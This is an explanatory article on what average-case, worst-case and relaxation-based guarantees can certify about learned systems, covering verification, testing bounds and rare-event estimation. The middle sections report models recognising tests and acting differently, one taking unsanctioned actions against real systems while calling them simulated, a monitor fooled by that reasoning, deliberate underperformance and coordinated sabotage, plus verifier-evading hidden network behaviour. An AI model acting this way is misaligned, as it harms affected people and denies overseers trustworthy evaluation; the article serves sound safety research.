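# Average-case, worst-case and relaxation-based guarantees for learned systems: what each can certify

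## What it means to guarantee a learned system's behaviour

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Image classifiers, chatbots and some aircraft controllers are learned systems. A long list of numbers determines what such a system does, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers how it will respond to an untested input. People who deploy learned systems therefore look for guarantees. An average-case guarantee limits how often the system fails on the kinds of input it usually receives. A worst-case guarantee rules out failure on every input in a stated set, which requires different evidence.

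The notation here follows *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. M is the system, and M(x) is its output on an input x. The failure check C returns 1 if an output is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. D is a probability distribution over inputs, and X is a set of inputs. In ARC's running example, M is an engineering assistant, x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C returns 1 if that action would cause large-scale harm.

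| Average-case guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|
| For x drawn at random from D, the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 is at most ε | C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in X |

### How the two guarantees relate

If the worst-case guarantee holds on X, the system's failure rate is zero under every distribution that produces only inputs from X. This is true even if the distribution is unknown, changes over time, or is chosen by an adversary. If a distribution produces inputs outside X with probability δ, the failure rate is at most δ, because failures can occur only on those inputs.

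It is much harder to go from a bound on the failure rate to a guarantee that no input fails. If the set of inputs is finite and the least likely of them has probability p, any failure makes the failure rate at least p, so a bound ε rules out every failure exactly when it is below p. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits, all equally likely. Each has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so even a proved bound of one in a trillion allows more than 10¹⁸ failing strings. For real-valued inputs with a smooth distribution, any single point has probability zero, so no positive ε is small enough to rule out every failure.

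Some researchers nevertheless think worst-case guarantees are too strict. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy worst-case definitions, and that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. They proposed requiring only that a network be robust with probability at least 1 − ε. Zhang et al. (2022), in *PRoA*, argue similarly and treat worst-case robustness as the special case where the tolerated probability of failure is 0%. This holds for a finite X if D gives every member positive probability. If D gives some inputs zero probability, the network can fail on them and still have a failure rate of zero.

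The strength of the argument for averages depends on how often the system runs and who picks the inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a billion independent queries is about 63%. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC said the main reason to care about tiny probabilities is that they can go up a lot under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in testing. Deliberate misuse is the extreme case, because someone who has found one failing input can send it repeatedly, which makes the failure rate for their queries 1.

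A very broad D may not combine the advantages of both. As ARC observes, the uniform distribution over a finite set includes every catastrophic input. But most of the catastrophic inputs it produces might be highly unrealistic, with few that would turn up in practice, so a low failure rate on random inputs may be a poor guide to the failure rate in use.

Language models choose their words partly at random, which the notation does not show, so the same x can lead to an acceptable output on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. Angell and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for ignoring this. One solution is to treat the random seed as part of the input. The worst-case guarantee then requires that no seed lead to a failure, which is hard to meet for a model that gives every possible text some small probability. A hybrid guarantee is more realistic. It requires that, for every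 prompt in X, the probability of failure over the random seeds be at most ε.

### Networks and specifications

Much of the work on worst-case guarantees concerns neural networks built from ReLU units. A neural network passes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds them up and adds a constant to get a number s. A ReLU unit then outputs max(0, s), which is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. A whole layer computes z = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W holds the weights and b the constants. The next layer does the same to z with its own W and b. Training adjusts the weights. The ReLU step makes the network's output piecewise linear, with bends where some unit switches between zero and a positive value. Without this step, all the layers would collapse into one linear function.

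The set X and the check C together form a specification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools that automatically try to prove or disprove that a network meets a specification. One benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advisory. For such a network, X might be all states in which another aircraft is close by on the left, and C might return 1 whenever the network advises a left turn.

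For image classifiers, the usual specification is local robustness. X contains every image within a small distance r of a given image, and C returns 1 if the classifier's label changes. The competition includes such problems for a network with 138 million parameters, with changes that range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Other specifications cover a much wider range in each input dimension. In a benchmark on control systems, X is a whole bounded state space, though it has only two to six dimensions. Some specifications do not quite fit the form C(M(x)). Certain database and video-streaming networks must give a larger output for a larger input, so the check has to compare two runs.

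A worst-case guarantee covers only the inputs in the set X. A proof that no tiny change of pixels alters the label of one photograph does not cover another photograph, or the same scene in fog. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model (an assumption about what an attacker can change) that natural distribution shift does not imply.

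### Attacks and certificates

One input is enough to refute a worst-case guarantee. An attack searches X for an x with C(M(x)) = 1, and anyone can check a successful attack by running the system on that x. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states verification as the question of whether any input in the domain satisfies the network's equations and yet gives an unsafe output. Answering "no" makes a claim about all of X, and checking its members one at a time is infeasible when there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

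A "no" therefore needs a certificate, a checkable object that establishes the guarantee, such as a proved bound on the network's output over all of X. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) argues that in safety-critical settings every such verdict should come with evidence that others can check independently. The software that finds the proof can then be large, complicated and untrusted, because only the small program that checks the certificate has to be correct.

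The competition's scoring has the same asymmetry. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and accept its answer only if it produces a valid counterexample. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing. If a tool wrongly declares a property proved and no rival finds a counterexample, the mistake can therefore go unnoticed. The SoundnessBench benchmark partly addresses this with specifications that contain planted counterexamples, chosen to be hard for standard attacks to find.

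A verification tool is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it can always determine whether a system is safe, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that returns "unknown" for every system is sound. Completeness alone is also easy, at least under the narrower definition in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which requires only that a tool return "true" whenever the property holds. An attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no failing input meets this definition, because it finds none when none exists, but it is wrong whenever it misses one. For safety, soundness has to come first, and giving up completeness means that some safe systems will go uncertified.

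Soundness also depends on how M is described. Proofs usually treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but real hardware rounds numbers, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences in the computing environment, and these networks misled every verifier tested. The proofs were correct for the mathematical function, but the network that runs is slightly different, and an attacker can make that difference matter a great deal.

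### Relaxation

Certificates for large X usually depend on a relaxation, an easier problem obtained by enlarging the set of possibilities. For example, a ferry operator may want to be sure that no mix of vehicles will overload the deck. Checking every possible queue would take too long, but the operator can assume that the heaviest lorry the law allows stands in every space. If the deck holds under that load, it holds under every real one. If it doesn't, the operator still can't tell whether any real queue would overload it. For neural networks, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a standard relaxation, which replaces the exact input-output behaviour of each ReLU unit with a simpler region that contains it. The enlarged problem includes some combinations of values that no real input could produce, but a bound that holds for every combination also holds for the real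 ones.

### What should count as a failure

C should not flag every wrong answer a capable system gives, because no system answers every hard question correctly and so no useful one would pass. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts a better target from Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, who asks for "acceptable" behaviour and sets two conditions on what counts as acceptable. First, we should be content with any model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input should not make a hard problem much harder.

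An honest mistake can be acceptable under these conditions, such as a medical model misreading an ambiguous scan. If such errors are rare, the requirement of high average reward already deals with them, and forbidding them outright would demand perfect diagnosis, which would violate the second condition. A model that refuses every request would also count as acceptable, which is why the first condition includes average reward. The check should catch behaviour that is inappropriate on every input, and deceiving the system's operators is a natural candidate. Hubinger notes that adding acceptability to the training objective gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds if the inputs in deployment differ from those in training.

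The line between catastrophic and merely undesirable behaviour is partly a matter of choice. ARC calls behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and gives a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as an example of something undesirable but not catastrophic. Christiano's 2016 essay *learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way, as an event we would not allow even once, but its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano counts an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and what it observed was plausible enough that we had a right to expect it to cope.

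Those qualifications do real work. Christiano assumes that some policies avoid catastrophe no matter what nature does, and a commenter on the essay objected that this fails if the check looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, since some environments would produce the bad outcome whatever the agent did. So either X has to leave such environments out or C has to judge the decision and not just the result. (Writing a C of this kind for a powerful system is a separate and unsolved problem.)

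### Other things called worst case

Alignment researchers also use "worst case" in a sense unrelated to inputs. In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for training methods that would work however the empirical facts about neural networks turn out. A method fails if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. In one such story, an AI trained on human ratings of predicted video learns to tamper with the cameras. The worst case here is the worst way training might go, and a method can pass without a proof about any particular network. Christiano does not expect this work to produce a literal proof of safety, only convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw.

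Buck Shlegeris's *worst case thinking in ai alignment* separates several reasons for assuming the worst that people often confuse. Cryptographers assume that every message has an eavesdropper, though most don't, because a solution for that case also works in all milder ones. A more direct reason is that an opponent is actively looking for weaknesses. This second reason is the relevant one for worst-case guarantees over inputs, because an opponent who chooses the input x can make a one-in-a-trillion failure happen every time.

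"Average case" also has a second meaning. In a later overview of its research, ARC describes methods for estimating a network's behaviour that are accurate in the "average case", meaning on average over networks with randomly chosen weights. Such a method can do well across random networks and still be badly wrong about a particular trained network.

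## What testing on samples can certify

### Clean test runs

Most evidence for average-case guarantees comes from testing. Testers draw n inputs independently from D, run M on each, and apply the failure check C to the outputs. Suppose every test passes, and let q be the true failure rate. Each test passes with probability 1 − q, so all n pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. Solving for q gives

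q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore put the limit on the failure rate at 0.0003. A system at that limit would fail about 300 times in a million uses, and the tests can't rule this out. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests, or 95 years at one test per second. Rare-event methods can need far fewer runs, but they use more information than the pass or fail results of random tests. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the limit this much. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence with the same n tests only raises the limit from 3/n to 6.9/n.

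The calculation assumes that the testers stopped changing the system before they drew the test prompts. A team that patches its model after each failure and reruns the same 10,000 prompts until the model passes them all can't use the calculation, because it has selected the model partly for passing those prompts. It needs to test the patched model on 10,000 new prompts.

The calculation also assumes that C catches every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models in its evaluations, and described the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. If a check catches a random half of all failures, n clean tests limit the true rate to about 6/n rather than 3/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of clean tests limits how common that kind is.

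### The chance of a failure in use

The upper limit doesn't give the probability that something will go wrong after deployment. That requires a prior, an assumption about how plausible each failure rate was before testing. Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, uses a uniform prior. If p is the probability that the system behaves acceptably on a given run, every value of p between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule multiplies this flat prior by pⁿ, and rescaling the result so that it integrates to 1 gives the density (n + 1)pⁿ. If the system then runs m more times under the same conditions, the probability that all m runs are acceptable is

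∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one failure in use is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

After n clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is about m/(n + m). If exactly one of the n + m runs fails, and its position is random, it falls among the m uses with that probability. A system that has passed a million tests therefore has roughly an even chance of failing at least once in its next million uses. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 99 tests for every use, which is infeasible for a widely used chatbot.

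Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, and it is, because it treats a failure rate above one half as being as likely as one below. A more optimistic prior gives a smaller chance of failure, but part of the reassurance then comes from the prior, and people who doubt the system's safety are likely to doubt the prior too.

### Conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes bounds

Testing measures the failure rate of a finished system, while conformal prediction adjusts the system's output to keep the failure rate at most α, a level chosen in advance. Suppose a medical model can answer with a set of possible diagnoses, and it fails when the set leaves out the right one. The developers take n cases with known diagnoses and give each a score for how badly the true diagnosis fits the model's prediction. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded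 up, as the threshold. With 99 cases and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. For a new patient, the model lists every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold.

This works because, if the new patient comes from the same distribution as the 99 old ones, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It lands above the 95th with probability at most 5%. The model can be as bad as you like, since a bad model just produces long lists. However, the guarantee averages over patients. A 5% failure rate is compatible with missing the diagnosis of every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the population. The smallest α that n cases can support is 1/(n + 1), so conformal prediction is no cheaper than plain testing when the target is very low. (Below that, the formula asks for a score beyond the largest one, and the model has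 to list everything.)

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to chatbot answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into separate claims and removes the least certain ones until the rest meet a calibrated threshold. It guaranteed with 80% to 90% probability that what remained was correct, while keeping most of the original text. This is useful for a reader who wants fewer errors, but it still allows an error rate of up to 10% to 20%, many orders of magnitude above one in a billion.

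PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") let training examples count as evidence, which the simple formula forbids. Before looking at the data, the developers choose a probability distribution P over possible networks. Training then produces another distribution, Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If networks drawn from Q make no errors on n training examples, then with confidence 1 − δ their average failure rate is at most

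[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

The bound holds for every Q at once, so it still applies to a Q trained on the examples. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0008 when the KL is zero, which is close to the limit for fresh tests, and about 0.1 when the KL is 1,000.

If Q is a single network and P assigns probability 2⁻ᵇ to a network that takes b bits to describe, KL is about 0.69b. A KL of 1,000 then corresponds to a network that can be described in about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Large networks need far more, which used to make such bounds vacuous, meaning no better than a trivial limit such as 100%. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed pretrained language models enough to prove the first bounds for them that beat random guessing. These bounds show that the models learned regularities that carry over to new text,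 but they are far too loose to limit how often a rare, dangerous behaviour occurs.

### When use differs from testing

All these bounds apply to D, the distribution that produced the test inputs. Let D′ be the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. There are two standard ways to bound how much worse the system can perform on D′ than on D.

The total variation distance between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. The failing inputs are one such set, so the failure rate under D′ is at most q plus this distance. Suppose 10,000 tests without a failure show that q is at most 0.0003, and the distance is 0.01. The failure rate in use could then be as high as 0.0103, or 10,300 failures per million inputs instead of 300.

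The other bound uses the largest density ratio. If no input is more than K times as likely under D′ as under D, then summing over the failing inputs shows that the failure rate under D′ is at most Kq. With K = 10, a limit of 0.0003 under D becomes 0.003 under D′. This bound is usually more useful for rare failures, because a low rate stays fairly low. But K is infinite if any kind of input that occurs in use could never have occurred in testing, and the bound then gives no limit.

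Neither bound is pessimistic without reason. A shift that moves probability onto exactly the failing inputs can reach both. The harder problem is to find the numbers. Before deployment the testers have no samples from D′, and even with samples they can't reliably estimate the total variation distance between two distributions over long documents. (Some training methods try to protect against every distribution within a chosen distance, which leaves developers with the problem of choosing it.)

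### Models that can recognise a test

Total variation also measures how easy it is to tell test inputs from inputs in real use. If an input is equally likely to come from D or D′, the best possible guesser identifies its source with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between D and D′. The distance is zero only if nobody can do better than a coin toss, and a guesser who is right 90% of the time shows that it is at least 0.8.

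A model may itself be able to tell whether it is being tested. Suppose 5% of real inputs contain a sign that never appears in tests, such as a date after the tests took place, and a model misbehaves only when it sees that sign. It passes every test, however many the testers run, but fails on 5% of its uses. Even if the tests are independent of one another, a real use is not another draw from the same process as the tests, because whether the model is being tested affects how it behaves. According to Hubinger, guaranteeing identical conditions would seem to require that training and deployment have no detectable differences, which is especially hard to achieve if the model is looking for them.

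If the developers did manage this, random sampling would work even against a hostile model. Hubinger considers a model that can't tell tests from use and therefore misbehaves at random, a strategy that succeeds if its first failure comes after the tests are over. With p again the probability of acceptable behaviour on each run, the strategy succeeds with probability pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is highest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). For n = m, the model passes all the tests with probability one half and then fails in use with probability one half, so the strategy succeeds one time in four. With 99 times as many tests as uses, it succeeds less than 0.4% of the time.

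Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warned in May that a system that can deceive and recognise evaluations could appear benign in tests and behave differently once deployed. It wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals so that they can detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Models' awareness of being tested had already affected at least one evaluation. According to the documentation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Ivanov, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

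### Evidence from 2026

AISI presented results from its pre-release model tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

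Suppose a model passed 10,000 tests without a failure but raised the question of whether it was being tested in 96% of them, leaving 400 in which it did not. If only those 400 tests resemble ordinary use, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/400, or 0.75%, instead of 0.03%. This is only an illustration, because a model that raises the question may decide that it isn't in a test, or may behave the same either way. The AISI figure shows that the model often raised the question in one test, but not how it would have behaved if the question had not come up.

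Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a method in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A tester needs that estimate to correct a measured failure rate, because the 43% could reflect many harmless changes or a few that matter a lot.

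It also isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing repeatedly in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Here the model's stated belief that it was in a test went together with worse behaviour, and Anthropic judged that biased reasoning had helped it reach that belief. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a separate incident at AISI and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly,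 that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's assessment also shows how much a failure rate depends on D. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no similarly severe or worse incidents beyond the four, which involved seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. Yet when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The one-in-69-million rate averages over a huge variety of tasks, almost none of which resemble the incidents.

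Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Those conditions had zero probability under D, so K was infinite, and more tests of the existing kinds wouldn't have helped. Anthropic has now added such exercises, but thinks other gaps probably remain. It is also cautious about the 80% and 30% figures, because the replications were simulations and the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. The replications show that the behaviour recurs under similar conditions, but not how often it occurs on the real internet.

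A single transcript can also mislead. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but when researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the runs. The failure check C can also be wrong. A monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. C was therefore most likely to err when the system's own reasoning had gone wrong, which is worse than the random misses considered earlier.

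The AISI incident gives a failure rate for one specific situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 10% to 36%. These runs show that the behaviour was not rare in that exercise, but they can't show how often it would occur in a different one. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict very different behaviour in use.

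In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's broader claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They wrote the review for METR, an independent evaluation group. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review assesses the company's evidence and adds no new tests.

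A safety case based on limited capabilities also applies to untested conditions, because a model that is unable to carry out an attack can't do so even when it thinks nobody is watching. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and a model might deliberately underperform on the tests evaluators use to measure capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. It calls unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but claims only that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. This difference matches what samples can support, since random tests will soon reveal a fault that appears everywhere. The report lists as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company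 expects.

### When averages are enough

Some uses can tolerate a model that sometimes fails. If each mistake does little harm and people can correct it, the total harm matters most, and a bound on the average harm per use also bounds the expected total. Hubinger considers cases where it takes several failures to cause real damage. With the uniform prior and as many uses as tests, the chance of at least one failure is about one half, but the chance of at least ten is about (1/2)¹⁰, or one in a thousand. This still assumes that the conditions in use match those in testing.

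Continued training can remove the need for that assumption. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. In debate training, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a human or simulated human judge decides, and the winner earns a reward. The developers continue this training after deployment, using debate to evaluate every action the system takes and retraining it every k steps. A model that behaved well during testing but badly afterwards would then face the same training pressure as before, on the inputs it meets in deployment.

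Suppose no single decision can lose more than ρ compared with what an aligned system would achieve. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions is at most a constant times ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times as much total loss, so the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks. An imperfect objective that still permits mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases adds a term proportional to ρε′T, which grows linearly with the number of decisions. Further training under the same objective cannot remove this term. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

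Their example keeps the stakes low by restricting what the system can do. An agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The example pessimistically treats each remaining error as if a malicious expert had chosen it. The question is then whether the agent could make enough errors in one session to sabotage the research. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, a session has 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one session in nine million. If the agent instead concentrates its errors, the same average rate allows ten of them in one session out of every ten. The error rate alone is therefore weak protection against a model that coordinates its mistakes, and the argument depends heavily on how many errors sabotage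 requires.

The authors don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. For example, the argument would need evidence that the model isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to carry out sabotage than the developers had calculated. The stakes also depend as much on the model's surroundings as on the model. Anthropic's testers thought their exercise was isolated, but it had an open internet connection, which made the stakes high.

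The argument doesn't apply where one action can do irreversible harm, since retraining can't undo it. Buhl and colleagues say that in such cases, their claims that the error rate stays low in use and that the remaining errors are tolerable both fail. They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. Similarly, Hubinger says online learning may raise the number of failures needed before a situation becomes unrecoverable, but presumably can't keep a deployed system from ever taking an action that is unrecoverable if it goes wrong. The argument could be extended by using debate on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Buhl and colleagues think this might keep the error rate low without retraining after the fact, but would only partly solve the problem of the remaining errors, because a single bad action that gets through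 could still do irreversible harm.

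## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

If a chatbot fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times a day, it fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. Estimating a failure rate q by ordinary testing, with a standard error of 10% of q, takes about 100/q runs, which is 10⁸ runs for a rate of one in a million and 10¹¹ for one in a billion. Rare-event methods need fewer runs. They either make failures more likely during testing and correct the estimate for this, or measure how close each run came to failing.

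### Random inputs and random outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. One prompt in a million may always trigger the failure, or every prompt may trigger it one time in a million because the model chooses its words partly at random. Let π(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x over its random choices. The overall failure rate is the average of π(x) over D, which is one in a million in both cases.

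In the first case, an attacker has to find the one bad prompt, and blocking it solves the problem. Blocking a particular prompt doesn't help in the second case, because any prompt will work if the attacker sends it often enough. Some of the methods below estimate how often random inputs cause a failure, and others estimate π(x) for a single fixed prompt.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common. Let p(x) be the probability of x under D and g(x) its probability under the proposal. Then

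q = Σ p(x) C(M(x)) = Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · C(M(x)).

The left-hand sum is an average over draws from D, and the right-hand sum is an average over draws from g, with each failure weighted by p(x)/g(x). If the proposal g makes a failing input a thousand times more likely than D does, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth. The identity also holds for random outputs, where x is the model's answer to a fixed prompt.

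The estimate is right on average as long as g gives some probability to every failing input that D can produce. How much it varies is another matter. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance of an estimate from N draws as

(q²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the fraction of draws that fail and χ² measures how far the mix of failures under g differs from the mix under D. An ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as D, and then a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build it without already knowing q.

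A bad mix can make the estimate much too low with no visible sign. Suppose failures of kind A have probability 10⁻⁶ under D and failures of kind B have probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so q is 10⁻⁵. The testers know only about A, and their proposal produces A half the time and B once in a billion draws. In 1,000 draws they see about 500 failures, each with weight 2 × 10⁻⁶, and they estimate q at 10⁻⁶, ten times too low. Almost every batch of 1,000 draws gives about the same wrong answer. The method is still unbiased, because about one batch in a million includes a B and gives an estimate of about 9, which is impossible for a probability. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures how uneven the observed weights are. It would look excellent here, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it can't certify coverage of failures that nobody has sampled.

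### Splitting

Splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of likelier ones. It needs a score s(x) that rises as the system gets closer to failure. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K means failure,

q = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The testers draw a few thousand inputs, keep the highest-scoring 10%, and copy these to restore the original number. They then change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes its score below the lowest score they kept, and repeat. Since each round keeps one input in ten, nine rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs about 10⁵ runs (20,000 per round) to estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁷ for ordinary sampling.

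The estimate is right only if the random changes explore everything above each threshold and the score rises along every route to failure. Suppose 99% of failures come from an exact trigger phrase, and an input with most of the phrase scores no higher than any other. The early rounds discard such inputs, the surviving copies lead only to the remaining 1% of failures, and the final estimate is a hundred times too low.

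Engineers usually write the score by hand, which is hard when the failure is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Wang and colleagues instead learn the score from labelled examples. It measures how close the model's internal representation of an input is to its representations of known failures. When they estimated how often an image classifier misreads slightly altered handwritten digits, splitting with the learned score had 400 to 500 times less error than splitting with a hand-written one. They also used the hidden states of a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to estimate the rate of jailbreaks among users of whom a small fraction η are attackers. The average error was 2.6% when η was at least one in a thousand, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison can't confirm that the estimates are that accurate.

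For jailbreaks, the method estimates how often the score passes a threshold, then multiplies that rate by precision divided by recall. Precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score above the threshold. Testers measure both on labelled examples. If the examples leave out a kind of jailbreak that scores low, the measured recall is too high and the estimated failure rate is too low.

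### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to predict how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. They measure π(x) for each test prompt and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln π), which rises with π. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a.

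For example, suppose the line gives π = 10⁻⁷ for the worst prompt in 100 and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000, so −ln π falls from about 16 to 8. Because the line is straight, −ln π halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for π is therefore about 2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 14% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have shown no failure.

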